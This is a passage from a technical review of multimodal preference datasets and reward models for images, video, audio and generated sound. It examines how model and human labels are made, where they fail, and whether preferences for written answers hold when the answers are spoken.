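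The stronger model doesn't win automatically. Two further models, the teachers, choose the winner, and sometimes they both prefer the weaker model's answer.

| Modality | Pairs kept | Stronger model | Weaker model | Candidates discarded | Kept pairs won by the stronger model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.6% | 83–89% |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 98–100% |
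| Video | 12,200 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.4% | 86–96% |
| Audio | 11,800 | R1-AQA-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 21.1% | 77–90% |
| | | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 26.6% | 66–81% |
| | | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 28.7% | 60–79% |

The discard rates imply that the 41,000 pairs come from roughly 49,000 to 52,000 candidates. The last column is calculated for this report from the published rates at which each teacher preferred the weaker model or called a tie. For example, Doubao preferred LLaVA's answer in 2.1% of candidates, and a pair is kept only if both teachers prefer the same answer. LLaVA's answer is therefore the preferred one in at most 2.1 of the 90 pairs kept from every 100 candidates.

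A reward model could therefore get nearly all the Qwen-LLaVA labels right from writing style alone, the same shortcut as with Gemini's answers in Align-Anything. Two Qwen models of different sizes probably write more alike, which makes the shortcut harder to use, though the larger model's answer is still preferred most of the time.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, call this fault textual style bias and argue that MM-RLHF has it too, because its winning answers often come from the better models. For each question about an image, their pipeline picks one of six models at random to write all the candidate answers. If every answer is good, they add noise to the image and ask the same model again. If every answer is poor, a commercial model is given the reference answer and writes a better one, which reintroduces some difference in style.

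They then trained reward models on 50,000 pairs from each dataset. The model trained on their pairs, labelled by GPT-5.2, was right 77.5% of the time across three benchmarks, against 71.2% for the model trained on MM-RLHF's human rankings. The MM-RLHF model did better on MM-RLHF's own benchmark, by 95% to 77%. The datasets differ in prompts and judges as well as styles, so the comparison doesn't show how much style matters, but it shows that model-made labels can be as useful as human ones.

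### From two judgments to one label

The teachers are OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro. Each one reads the question and both answers, and assesses the answers on five criteria: fluency, relevance, accuracy and completeness, reasoning, and safety. It returns an overall score from 0 to 10 for each answer, a verdict (A, B or equal), and written reasons covering the five criteria. Unlike Align-Anything's judges, the teachers don't score each criterion separately.

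The scoring guide bases the score on how many criteria an answer fails. An answer with minor issues on one or two criteria can get 6 to 8, while one that is deficient on two or three gets 3 to 5. This suits long answers with scattered faults better than short factual ones. For example, a fluent, relevant and harmless sentence that names the wrong instrument fails only on accuracy, and the guide doesn't make clear how low its score should be.

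In an invented example, a dog barks in a recording, then a door creaks open and someone climbs stairs. The question is what happens after the bark. Answer A is "a door opens and someone goes upstairs", and answer B is "someone knocks on the door". The table shows how the rules apply to this pair under two different sets of teacher judgments.

| | Teachers agree | Teachers conflict |
|---|---|---|
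| GPT-4o-mini | A 8, B 5, prefers A | A 7, B 6, prefers A |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | A 9, B 4, prefers A | A 5, B 7, prefers B |
| Outcome | kept, A preferred, scores 8.5 and 4.5 | discarded |

In the first case, the software averages the scores. GPT-4o-mini may have noted that only A mentions the stairs, and Doubao that nobody knocks. Since the two explanations complement each other, the software joins them criterion by criterion. (When the teachers agree fully, it keeps the more complete explanation, or picks one at random.)

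The pair then passes six filters, which remove pairs with nearly identical answers, empty answers or refusals, scores that contradict the verdict, missing reasons, two poor answers, or reasons that count against the declared winner.

In the second case, Doubao mistakes the creak for a knock. Kong and colleagues drop the pair from the dataset, although A is clearly right. People audit a random 5% of such conflicts, but none of the conflicting pairs go back into the training data. Kong and colleagues also drop any pair that either teacher rates as a tie.

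Kept pairs count as hard if their final scores are less than 2 points apart, and 11,600 pairs (28% of the dataset) meet this definition. For example, if GPT-4o-mini gave a pair 7 and 6 and Doubao gave it 8 and 7, the averages would be 7.5 and 6.5, and the pair would be hard. Hard pairs are therefore those where both teachers' scores show the same small difference, since the dataset excludes pairs difficult enough to make the teachers disagree.

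### How the sound reached the teachers

Kong and colleagues don't explain how the teacher models were given the recordings. The annotation prompt they publish has a slot for an image file but none for audio. It may be just the image version of a general template, since their training prompts have a slot for any kind of file. They report a score for GPT-4o-mini on their audio test, so that model must have received the speech in some form, but they report no audio score for Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, the version of Doubao they tested.

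If a teacher couldn't accept audio, it may have worked from a caption or transcript. In the example, a caption such as "a dog barks, then a noise at the door" wouldn't be enough to tell whether someone knocked. Two teachers given the same caption could both give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

An earlier video project gives some idea of the risk. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V describe each video from ten frames and ChatGPT judge answers using the description. They compared ChatGPT's choices on 490 pairs of answers with those of GPT-4V, which saw the frames. Leaving out ties, the two agreed just over 70% of the time. They would have disagreed on some pairs even if both had seen the frames, but 70% is low for judges that are supposed to be interchangeable.

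Anyone who wants to use the 11,800 audio pairs should first have people, or a model known to accept audio, relabel a few hundred of them.

### A human check, and signs of shared errors

Kong and colleagues had four annotators review 300 pairs, 100 from each modality and about half of them hard. The majority choice matched the label on 82% of image pairs, 82% of video pairs and 85% of audio pairs. At least three of the four accepted the written reasons in 76% to 80% of cases.

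The labels in the full dataset may be somewhat better than this, because hard pairs make up half the sample but only 28% of the dataset. For example, if the labels were right on 75% of hard pairs and 91% of easy ones, they would be right on 83% of the sample and about 86% of the dataset. The paper doesn't give separate figures for hard and easy pairs, or report how often the annotators preferred the stronger model. The latter figure would show whether the teachers match people any better than a rule of always choosing the stronger model, which would agree with the teachers on at least 83% of image pairs.

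The annotators' kappa of 0.81 corresponds to about 90% raw agreement on a two-way choice, compared with about 62% among Align-Anything's raters on questions about video and sound. Agreement was presumably higher partly because conflicting pairs had already been removed. The annotators also reviewed the teachers' reasons, which may have raised agreement, as shared critiques could have in Align-Anything.

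Even so, 83% is lower than it should be if the two teachers made unrelated mistakes. As in the estimate for Align-Anything's raters, let p be the chance that a teacher picks the better answer, here at least one half. The teachers then contradict each other on a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs and agree on the wrong answer for a share (1 − p)². The second can be at most half the first:

$$(1-p)^2 \le p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p)$$

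This holds even if some pairs are harder than others, as long as the teachers never do worse than chance. For video, 19.4% of candidates were discarded, including 10.9% because GPT-4o-mini gave a tie. That leaves at most 8.5% of candidates on which the teachers contradicted each other, and they agreed on the wrong answer for at most 4.3%, or about 5% of the pairs kept. The annotators rejected 18 of the 100 video labels.

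Some of the gap comes from the additional hard pairs in the sample and from pairs the annotators considered a tie, and the sample is small, at 100 pairs. Shared errors are a likely cause of the rest, and a second teacher helps little against mistakes that most models make. This explanation would fit the results of Chan and colleagues, who tested more than 20 models as judges and found common failures, such as misperceiving the input or letting one modality dominate the others.

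### What the test scores show about the data

Omni-RRM's accuracy on outside tests is indirect evidence about the quality of the labels. The table compares the 7B version with its base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and with a version trained on the same pairs without the written reasons.

| Test | Source of the labels | Untrained | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | people | 57.5% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
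| ShareGPT-V (video) | ChatGPT, reading captions | 66.3% | 68.7% | 80.2% |
| Audio-HH-RLHF (speech) | people, for the original text | 62.4% | 64.3% | 66.8% |

Kong and colleagues describe the video answers as human-rated, but this test is built from the caption-based ChatGPT scores described above. The 80.2% therefore measures agreement with another AI judge, on pairs chosen for a large difference in score. It doesn't show that people would agree with Omni-RRM about video.

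People did make the labels in the audio test, but they made them for written conversations. Kong and colleagues turned the prompts into synthetic speech and kept the labels because they found no suitable test with real recordings. A model can therefore do well by transcribing the speech and judging the answers as text. The test has no music, background noise or everyday sounds that a model could mistake for something else.

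Images therefore have the best human-labelled evidence, and the improvement there is large. Most of it depends on the written reasons, which added 12.3 points on images and 11.5 on video but only 2.5 on audio. The audio gain may be small because the teachers' reasons had little basis in the recordings, or because synthetic speech is a poor match for the training questions.

A further experiment trained the smaller 3B model on parts of the dataset.

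| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench (images) | ShareGPT-V (video) | Audio-HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.7% | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| Everything | 41,000 | 58.5% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| No video | 28,800 | 55.7% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| No images | 24,000 | 53.0% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Audio only | 11,800 | 52.4% | 65.8% | 63.8% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that training on each modality helps with the others. They may be right, but removing a modality also makes the training set smaller, and they didn't compare training sets with equal numbers of pairs. Results from the larger, 7B model support the conclusion less. Trained on image pairs alone, it scored 68.0% on VL-RewardBench, slightly above the 67.1% it scored with all three modalities.

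More surprisingly, training on audio questions alone raised video accuracy by 7.7 points, while adding the 12,200 video pairs to the image and audio pairs raised it by only 0.4. Most of what the model learned for this test seems to be a general skill of comparing two written answers. This helps anyone with little video data, but it also makes the score a poor test of whether the video labels are correct. The experiment has no run without audio, which would have shown what the audio pairs add.

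### Keeping more of the difficult pairs

Discarding conflicts does the most harm in audio, where data is scarcest. By the same subtraction as for video, the teachers contradicted each other on at most 5% of candidates from the two Qwen image models, but possibly on as many as 17% from the two Qwen audio models. Omni-RRM also still struggles with close pairs. On the audio test, the 7B version was right on 78% of pairs whose answers the teachers scored more than 2 points apart, and on 61% of closer pairs.

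In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues recheck pairs from existing datasets when their reward model disagrees with the label. Several other models vote on each disputed pair, judging it twice with the answers in opposite orders. The majority decides the label, and they discard a pair only if the vote is tied. Adding five public datasets to their own data without this step lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. With it, accuracy rose to 80.5%, and 929,000 of the 942,000 pairs remained. The voting models can still share errors, however.

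They also check for position bias, the tendency of a judge to favour an answer because of where it appears. GPT-5.2 scores all the answers to a prompt together and then each one alone, and a pair is kept only if both methods give the same winner. This removed about 68,000 of 405,000 pairs and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%, so discarding pairs can be worthwhile when it catches a known fault. Omni-Preference's rules for merging judgments don't include judging each pair again with the answers swapped, so if both teachers favour the first answer, the bias would go undetected.

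Another fault is that a judge may be unable to answer the question correctly. Omni-Preference's teachers have to come up with an ideal answer before scoring, which doesn't help if they would get the question wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the judge a reference answer, with a warning that it may contain errors. Question-answering datasets usually come with reference answers, so adding them would be an easy improvement for questions with a definite answer, such as how many times a bell rings.

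For questions without one, a judge can gather evidence. In *Anyprefer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 58,000 pairs covering text, photographs, medical images and robot control, but not audio. For a photograph, the model to be trained writes five answers. Other models detect and outline the objects and write a short caption, and GPT-4o uses that information to rank the answers. The best and worst answers form a pair, which GPT-4o then rates for quality. If the rating is too low, the system rewrites the instructions for both the answering model and the judge, then tries again.

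In a human check, the judge was right 89.6% of the time with tools and rewriting, and 67.2% without. Zhou and colleagues picked the examples by hand, 100 for each condition, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. The effect on training was much smaller. On image questions, tools raised the average benchmark score from 67.9 to 68.8, and rewriting raised it to 69.6. In a larger review of 800 examples, people were asked how difficult and how satisfactory the data was, so the review doesn't show how many winners were correct.

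The approach should also work for audio. A speech recogniser could transcribe the speech, and a sound-event detector could list other sounds with their times, such as a bark at one second, a door at three and footsteps from four. Either teacher could then check a claim like "someone knocks" against that list, even if it can't process audio. The two teachers would need different detectors, though, or both would repeat the same detector's mistakes.

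## VAPref-10K and V2A-DPO: preferences over generated sound and video

Omni-Preference compares only written answers. When the output is a soundtrack or a video with its own sound, the sound and picture can be out of sync, a fault that text can't have. For example, a hammer might land a third of a second before the clang, even though the picture is convincing and the sound is clean. Align-Anything-200K has small shares of generated sound and generated video but no task that combines them, and none of its ten criteria covers synchronization.

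Most of the newer preference data covers two tasks. In V2A, a model adds sound to a silent video, often guided by a short text prompt. In T2AV, it generates the video and sound together from text. Comparisons suit both tasks because there is rarely one correct soundtrack. Peng and Zhang (2026) point out in *HarmoniDPO* that several soundtracks could plausibly accompany the same footage, so a model that learns to reproduce the original recording isn't learning what listeners prefer.

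### VAPref-10K: prompts from real footage

VAPref-10K contains human choices between generated videos with sound (T2AV). To get prompts, *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,173 real clips from YouTube, the Chinese video site Bilibili, films and TV series, and trimmed them to 5–10 seconds. The clips cover dialogue, voice-over, music, cinematic ambience, environmental events and talks.

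A multimodal model, Qwen3.5-Omni, describes each clip. Its captions are full of timestamps and sentence fragments, which don't work well as instructions to a video generator, so a second Qwen model rewrites them. An invented example:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Caption | "0.0–1.4 s: cook slides onions into pan. 1.4 s: loud sizzle. 2.0–3.1 s: off-screen voice, 'Two minutes!' 3.1–5.0 s: cook looks up, nods." |
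| Prompt | "In a busy restaurant kitchen, a cook slides chopped onions into a hot pan, which sizzles loudly. Someone off screen shouts 'Two minutes!' and the cook looks up and nods." |

The prompt keeps the order of events but no longer specifies when the sizzle starts, so a rater has to judge the timing from the picture. About 9,000 of the 10,083 rewritten prompts passed the quality checks. The real clips supply only the prompts, and both responses in every pair are generated.

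Prompts based on real footage combine sounds and actions that belong together, but they are also demanding. One published prompt is more than 200 words long and asks for yellow neckerchiefs, lemon slices on two glasses and two lines of spoken Japanese. As with Align-Anything's rewritten prompts, raters will probably often have to choose between two clips that each miss part of the prompt.

### Hard pairs and easy pairs

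| Pool | Pairs | Source of the two clips | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, hard | 9,146 | one model, two random seeds | people |
| Training, easy | 4,390 | two models of clearly different quality | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Test, easy | 400 | pairs with a clear quality gap | people |
| Test, hard | 250 | as in the hard training pairs | people |
| Test, new models | 500 | Kling 2.6, Wan 2.6, two versions of Veo 3.1, Sora 2 | people |

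VAPref-10K's announced total of 10,300 comparisons equals the hard training pairs plus the 1,150 test pairs. The 4,390 easy training pairs are not part of the dataset.

A generator starts from noise set by a random seed, so changing the seed lets one model produce two different clips from the same prompt. Both clips share the model's usual look and sound, which rules out the style shortcut found in Omni-Preference. The easy pairs still allow the shortcut because they pair a clip from a weaker generator, Ovi, with one from LTX-2 or, for speech, daVinci-MagiHuman.

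Huang and colleagues still include some easy pairs, because a model that starts with near-ties may give unstable answers and struggle to learn the format of a judgment. They train on the easy pool first and the hard pool second.

The two pools also differ in label quality. In pilot tests on 200 pairs from each pool, Gemini's choice matched the human one on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. People therefore labelled every hard pair, while the easy pairs kept Gemini's labels. If the 80% rate holds across the easy pool, about 880 of its labels differ from what a person would have chosen.

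### What the annotators recorded

For each hard pair, an annotator picks the better clip and marks which criteria justify the choice. The five criteria are match with the prompt, consistency between picture and sound, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence. Annotators compare clips instead of scoring them because Huang and colleagues expect people to use number scales differently.

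With the marked criteria, developers can see some of the reasons for a rater's choice. If a rater prefers clip 1 and marks only audio quality, a developer knows that the sound decided the choice. But raters mark only the winner's advantages, so the record doesn't show whether clip 1 had the worse picture.

Gemini, rather than a person, writes each critique, an explanation with scores for each criterion. The group keeps a critique only if Gemini picks the same clip as the annotator and gives that clip the higher score on every marked criterion. For the 9,146 pairs, 4,436 critiques passed.

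The paper doesn't report the number of annotators or how often two of them agreed, which is a serious gap for pairs this close. The 60% match between Gemini and people doesn't show which is the weaker judge. For example, if people pick the better clip 70% of the time, Gemini picks it 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they would agree on 60% of pairs even though Gemini is the better judge.

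The same problem affects the results for VA-Judger, the reward model. It matched 66% of human choices on the hard test pairs, compared with 55% for its base model. If a person is right 80% of the time, two people would agree on 68% of pairs, and VA-Judger would have little room to improve. Collecting a second label on a few hundred pairs would be a cheap way to measure how often people agree.

The pairs from new models suggest that one aspect of a clip can dominate people's choices. CLAP, a model that measures how well a sound matches a text, agreed with 66% of these choices without using the video, slightly more than VA-Judger's 63%. A measure of the audio's production quality favoured the losing clip 64% of the time. For these five generators, people apparently cared more about whether the sound matched the text than about how polished it was. But CLAP was no better than chance on the other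 two test sets, so this may not hold for other generators.

### V2A-DPO: a scoring model picks the pairs

In *V2A-DPO*, Chan, Gang and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on human ratings and used it to choose most of the preference pairs for video-to-audio generation. They generated 10,000 soundtracks for 2,000 videos from VGGSound, a large collection of short clips with everyday sounds. People rated each soundtrack Good, Medium or Bad.

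The scoring model, AudioScore, predicts the probability of each rating from five automatic measurements: how well the sound fits the video, how well it fits the text, how far the sound and video are out of sync, how clearly a classifier recognises the sound, and the quality of any speech. AudioScore then scored five new soundtracks for each of 50,000 videos. For each video, the soundtrack with the highest probability of Good became the preferred example, and the one with the highest probability of Bad became the rejected example.

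Suppose the video shows someone chopping carrots, and to keep things short there are only four candidates, with invented probabilities:

| Soundtrack | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: crisp chops, in time with the knife | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| b: chops in time, with a faint hiss | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| c: kitchen noise, no chopping | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| d: crisp chops, slightly late | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

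Soundtrack a wins and d loses. Soundtrack c is the least likely to be Good, but the rule picks the loser using only the probability of Bad. The dataset leaves out b and c.

The rule can also select the same soundtrack as both winner and loser. This could happen to one with probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 if all the others are almost certainly Medium. A further filter, which Chan and colleagues don't describe, presumably removed such cases and left about 46,000 pairs.

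They also measure how easy each pair is, by averaging the two gaps in probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(p^{w}_{\text{Good}} - p^{l}_{\text{Good}}) + (p^{l}_{\text{Bad}} - p^{w}_{\text{Bad}})\bigr]$$

where w is the winner and l the loser. For a and d this is ½[(0.70 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.10)] = 0.45. Training starts with pairs above 0.7, so this one waits for the second stage.

With that threshold, 81% of pairs count as easy, which is a lot for soundtracks by the same generator. Either the generator's outputs vary greatly in quality or AudioScore is overconfident, and the group reports no test of AudioScore on held-out human ratings. Training on the easy pairs first also helped only slightly, lowering the distance between generated and real audio from 52.7 to 51.4 and the average misalignment from 0.36 to 0.35 seconds.

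The remaining 2,000 or so pairs, about 4% of the total, have human labels. Chan and colleagues added them because AudioScore can't measure aesthetic appeal (whether the sound draws the listener in) well. These pairs all go into the second stage. It isn't clear that they helped, since the experiments include no run without them and no listening test.

Training on the full set reduced the misalignment of one generator, MMAudio, from 0.44 to 0.35 seconds. The drop in distance from real audio, from 60.6 to 51.4, is better evidence that the pairs are useful, because AudioScore uses misalignment as an input but doesn't use this distance.

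### Text-to-audio: from one score to three

Preference data for sound generated from text goes back to early 2024, when Liao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BATON*, asked people to answer yes, no or skip to whether a clip matched its prompt. They used about half of the 2,763 clips to test whether every requested sound was present, and 28% of those failed. They used the rest to test whether sounds came in the right order, and 59% of those failed.

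Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) later turned these labels into pairs in *TangoFlux* by matching a "yes" clip with a "no" clip for the same prompt. A prompt with two "yes" clips and three "no" clips can supply six pairs, while a prompt with only "yes" clips supplies none.

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) built Audio-Alpaca's 15,025 preference pairs without human labels, using the outputs of one generator, Tango. For 38% of the pairs, Tango produced four clips from the same caption, and the clip with the highest CLAP score was preferred to each of the others. For the rest, GPT-4 altered the caption, for example by changing race cars to bicycles or having a sewing machine start before a man speaks instead of after. The clip made from the altered caption became the rejected one if it also had the lower CLAP score. The researchers then dropped pairs whose scores were too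 close together or too far apart.

This is clever, but it depends on Tango following its captions and on CLAP detecting when it doesn't. The clips that failed Liao and colleagues' order test also came from Tango. *T2A-Feedback* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested CLAP on recordings of two events, each with a correct caption and one that reversed the events. CLAP chose the correct caption 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. So some of the winners among Audio-Alpaca's 4,752 pairs about timing and order probably have the events in the wrong order too.

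T2A-Feedback replaces the single CLAP score with three scores. A language model splits the caption into events, and a separation model then extracts the sound of each event from the clip.

- The event score measures how well each extracted sound fits its description and keeps the lowest result, so that two clear sounds can't make up for a missing third.
- The order score compares the starting times with the caption. It subtracts the share of event pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. If a caption asks for a voice, a sewing machine and a door, and the machine comes first, two of the three pairs are right and the score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33.
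- The harmony score predicts how pleasant and well blended the clip sounds, on a scale from 1 to 4. It comes from a small model trained on about 2,000 clips that people had rated.

The order score was right 79% of the time on the test with two reversed events, but only 58% of the time with three events. For harmony, any two of the three annotators gave the same rating on 64% to 69% of test clips, so people disagree a fair amount about what sounds pleasant.

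The dataset has 41,627 captions with six clips each, two from each of three generators. Wang and colleagues combine the three rankings into one overall ranking for training. They also keep the separate scores, so a developer can build preference pairs based on order alone.

The two datasets were compared by training the same generator on each with DPO and testing it on 100 long, story-like prompts. The table shows how often each DPO-trained version beat the original generator.

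| Criterion | Judge | Audio-Alpaca | T2A-Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events present | people | 65% | 68% |
| | automatic score | 55% | 58% |
| Order | people | 64% | 62% |
| | automatic score | 52% | 64% |
| Harmony | people | 59% | 68% |
| | automatic score | 49% | 52% |

The automatic order score shows a large advantage for T2A-Feedback, but the two human judges heard none. They did hear a difference in harmony, and the harmony score is the only one of the three trained on human ratings. With 100 prompts, a nine-point gap could still be partly due to chance.

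### When picture and sound don't fit

Separate scores matter even more when one response contains both a picture and a sound. *JavisDiT++* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automatically ranks generated videos on sound, picture, and the match between them, including synchrony. One clip beats another only if it ranks higher on all three. The invented scores below show why averaging would be risky.

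| | Sound | Picture | Match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Clip 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

By average score, clip 1 wins, and training would push the generator towards attractive clips whose sound doesn't fit. Under the stricter rule, neither clip wins, so the pair is dropped. In the group's experiments, both approaches improved picture and sound quality by about the same amount, but misalignment fell from 0.81 to 0.78 with the stricter rule and didn't improve with averaging.

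Each of 30,000 captions had four candidate clips, three generated and one real. These produced about 25,000 pairs, and the real clip was preferred in roughly 70% of them. When Liu and colleagues left out the real clips, training made the generator's videos less realistic. They think the differences between generated clips were too small to learn from.

Another explanation, suggested by the tests on VAPref-10K, is that the automatic labels in JavisDiT++ may have been close to random for pairs of generated clips. In those tests, similar automatic measures matched human choices only 47% to 56% of the time on pairs of clips from the same model. Comparisons with a real clip may have worked because even an inaccurate measure can usually rank those pairs correctly. If so, close pairs are worth collecting only with human labels or a much better scoring model.

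But human labels don't guarantee synchrony. Huang and colleagues used VA-Judger to train LTX-2, and viewers chose the result 62% of the time in three-way comparisons, compared with 28% for a version trained on separate automatic measures and 10% for the original. Yet training with VA-Judger raised LTX-2's estimated misalignment from 0.43 to 0.59, while training on the automatic measures lowered it to 0.23. Huang and colleagues argue that the version trained on automatic measures merely exploited a measure that was part of its reward, but they don't explain why their own model's misalignment rose.

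The measure may be the cause, since it agreed with people on only 49% of the hard test pairs. The criteria could also be the cause, because VAPref-10K has only one for consistency between picture and sound. A rater who marks it may mean that the bark comes exactly when the dog opens its mouth, or just that there is a dog and it barks.

Developers could easily add pairs that differ only in timing by matching a well-synchronised clip with a copy whose sound starts a fifth of a second late. The longer the delay, the easier the pair would be to judge. People would still have to decide how much a delay matters compared with other flaws, such as a blurred face.

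## Whether preferences for written answers hold when the answers are spoken

Preference data for generated sound usually has to come from new listening tests. For speech, however, text datasets already hold hundreds of thousands of labelled answers, which a speech synthesiser can read aloud at low cost. Developers can reuse those labels without new listening tests if people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them.

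Reusing preferences for written answers is tempting because there is little preference data for audio. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Those papers drew on six datasets in which people compared sounds directly, and three of these concerned music.

Kong and colleagues converted only the prompts to speech for their audio test. Converting the answers is riskier, because the preference label then applies to a recording that no rater has heard.

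Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people rate 80 GPT-4 answers both as text and as audio, on a scale from 0 to 2. Scores for helpfulness, relevance and correctness hardly differed between the two formats. The score for suitable length was 1.70 for text and 1.44 for audio, mostly because listeners found the answers too long. Audio also scored lower for amount of information and ease of understanding. People rated each answer on its own, so the test doesn't show how often the preferred answer in a pair would change when both are spoken.

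### The same answers, read and heard

For *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts, each with two responses, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A quarter of the pairs came from the tenth of the collection where the two responses differed most in length. The researchers used a speech synthesiser, Kokoro, to record all 200 responses in one neutral voice, then checked the recordings for glitches and mispronunciations.

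The study recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to read the responses and half to hear them. Twelve failed an attention check, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged 20 pairs, so each response received 8 to 10 ratings in each modality.

Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, then received the two responses one after the other. They scored each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. Most annotation pages show written answers side by side, but readers here got them in sequence, so layout couldn't explain a difference between readers and listeners.

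For each prompt, the researchers averaged the scores and compared the two groups' winners. Readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53 prompts out of 100, about what coin flips would give. The groups also differed in how they scored:

| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained when a response is longer by one standard deviation | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Average gap in score when a rater chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
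| Median gap in score when a rater chose a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

Longer answers did better in both text and audio. The advantage was smaller in audio, though the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.045). Both groups also favoured whichever response came second, by about 2.6 points in audio and with no clear difference in text. Alternating the order cancels this effect across a panel, but not within a single label. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend recording scores for audio, because an analyst can later correct a score for order but not a bare choice.

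The smaller gaps in audio matter for anyone who turns scores into labels. If a developer counted any gap under 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' declared preferences would become ties, since their median gap was 20, while most of the readers' would remain preferences.

### How reliable a panel is

Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. The rest comes from differences in raters' strictness and taste, and from inconsistency. A value of 1 would mean that the scores depend only on the response, and 0 would mean that they contain no information about it.

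Averaging over more raters cancels some of the noise. If raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, R_k, from the reliability of one rater, R₁. It also works in reverse:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)\,R_1}, \qquad R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)\,R_k}$$

The audio panels had about nine raters and a reliability of 0.81. One listener therefore has a reliability of 0.81 / (9 − 8 × 0.81) ≈ 0.32, and three listeners have 3 × 0.32 / (1 + 2 × 0.32) ≈ 0.59. The text panels had a reliability of 0.74, which gives 0.24 for one reader and 0.49 for three.

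| Raters | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Broukhim and colleagues follow a common convention in which reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 to 0.9 is good. They conclude that reliability is poor with one rater, moderate with three or four, and good or nearly so with nine. The formula gives the same results and predicts that good reliability would take seven listeners or ten readers. This doesn't establish that listeners are more reliable, because the difference between the modalities could be due to chance (p = 0.12 for the panels).

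These figures describe scores for single responses, but a preference label depends on the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose every panel scores the answers to an easy question at about 85 and 84, and the answers to a hard one at about 60 and 61. The scores would be very reliable because the panels agree that the first two answers are better than the last two, but the winner within each pair would still be close to random.

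### What 53% agreement shows

A panel of nine can give reliable scores and still not reliably identify the winner of a close pair. In the data, one randomly chosen listener picked the same winner as the full listening panel on only 60% of prompts, and one reader matched the reading panel on 61%, even though the rater's own score was part of the panel's average.

For a subset of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues also split the raters within each modality into random halves and compared the halves' winners. Two groups of readers agreed on 54% of prompts, and two groups of listeners agreed on 56%. Full panels are twice as large, so they would agree more often, on about 58% of prompts for text and 61% for audio if the noise follows a bell curve. Under the same assumption, a reading panel and a listening panel with identical underlying preferences would agree on about 59%.

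With 100 prompts, the observed 53% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is compatible with preferences that are unrelated across modalities and with preferences that are identical. (Identical preferences would probably give a little more than 59%, because the 30 prompts were noisier than the full set.) The result is good evidence that a label from a few readers won't predict what a few listeners choose, but weak evidence that the switch to speech is the reason.

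Better evidence that speech changes some preferences comes from a model of the individual score gaps, which allows for noise between raters. The model fitted significantly better when the effect of modality could vary by prompt. This effect averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so speech moved preferences in different directions on different prompts. A developer therefore can't correct converted labels with a general rule such as "prefer the shorter answer".

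Context may partly explain why preferences change when answers are spoken. The winner changed 35% of the time on the 60 prompts that make sense on their own, and 68% of the time on the 40 that need the previous turn to be understood. If this holds up in a larger sample, converted labels are safer for self-contained prompts than for those that depend on the previous turn.

### What listeners and readers noticed

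Raters gave 658 optional explanations for their choices. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often than readers did, while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners focus on whether an answer helps the user, while readers focus on its content.

One of the largest reversals was on a prompt asking for an interesting fact about fish. One response gives three facts and the other gives one. Readers scored the three-fact response 82 and the one-fact response 48, and one reader complained that the latter gave only a single fact. Listeners scored them 58 and 91, and one listener complained that the three-fact response went off course by giving three.

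In another case, a film recommendation ends with invented dialogue. Readers barely minded, presumably because they could skip the extra text, and scored the response 68 against 66 for the other one. Listeners had to sit through the dialogue and scored the response 34 against 75. In a third case, a wrestling storyline breaks off halfway. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it as the better story.

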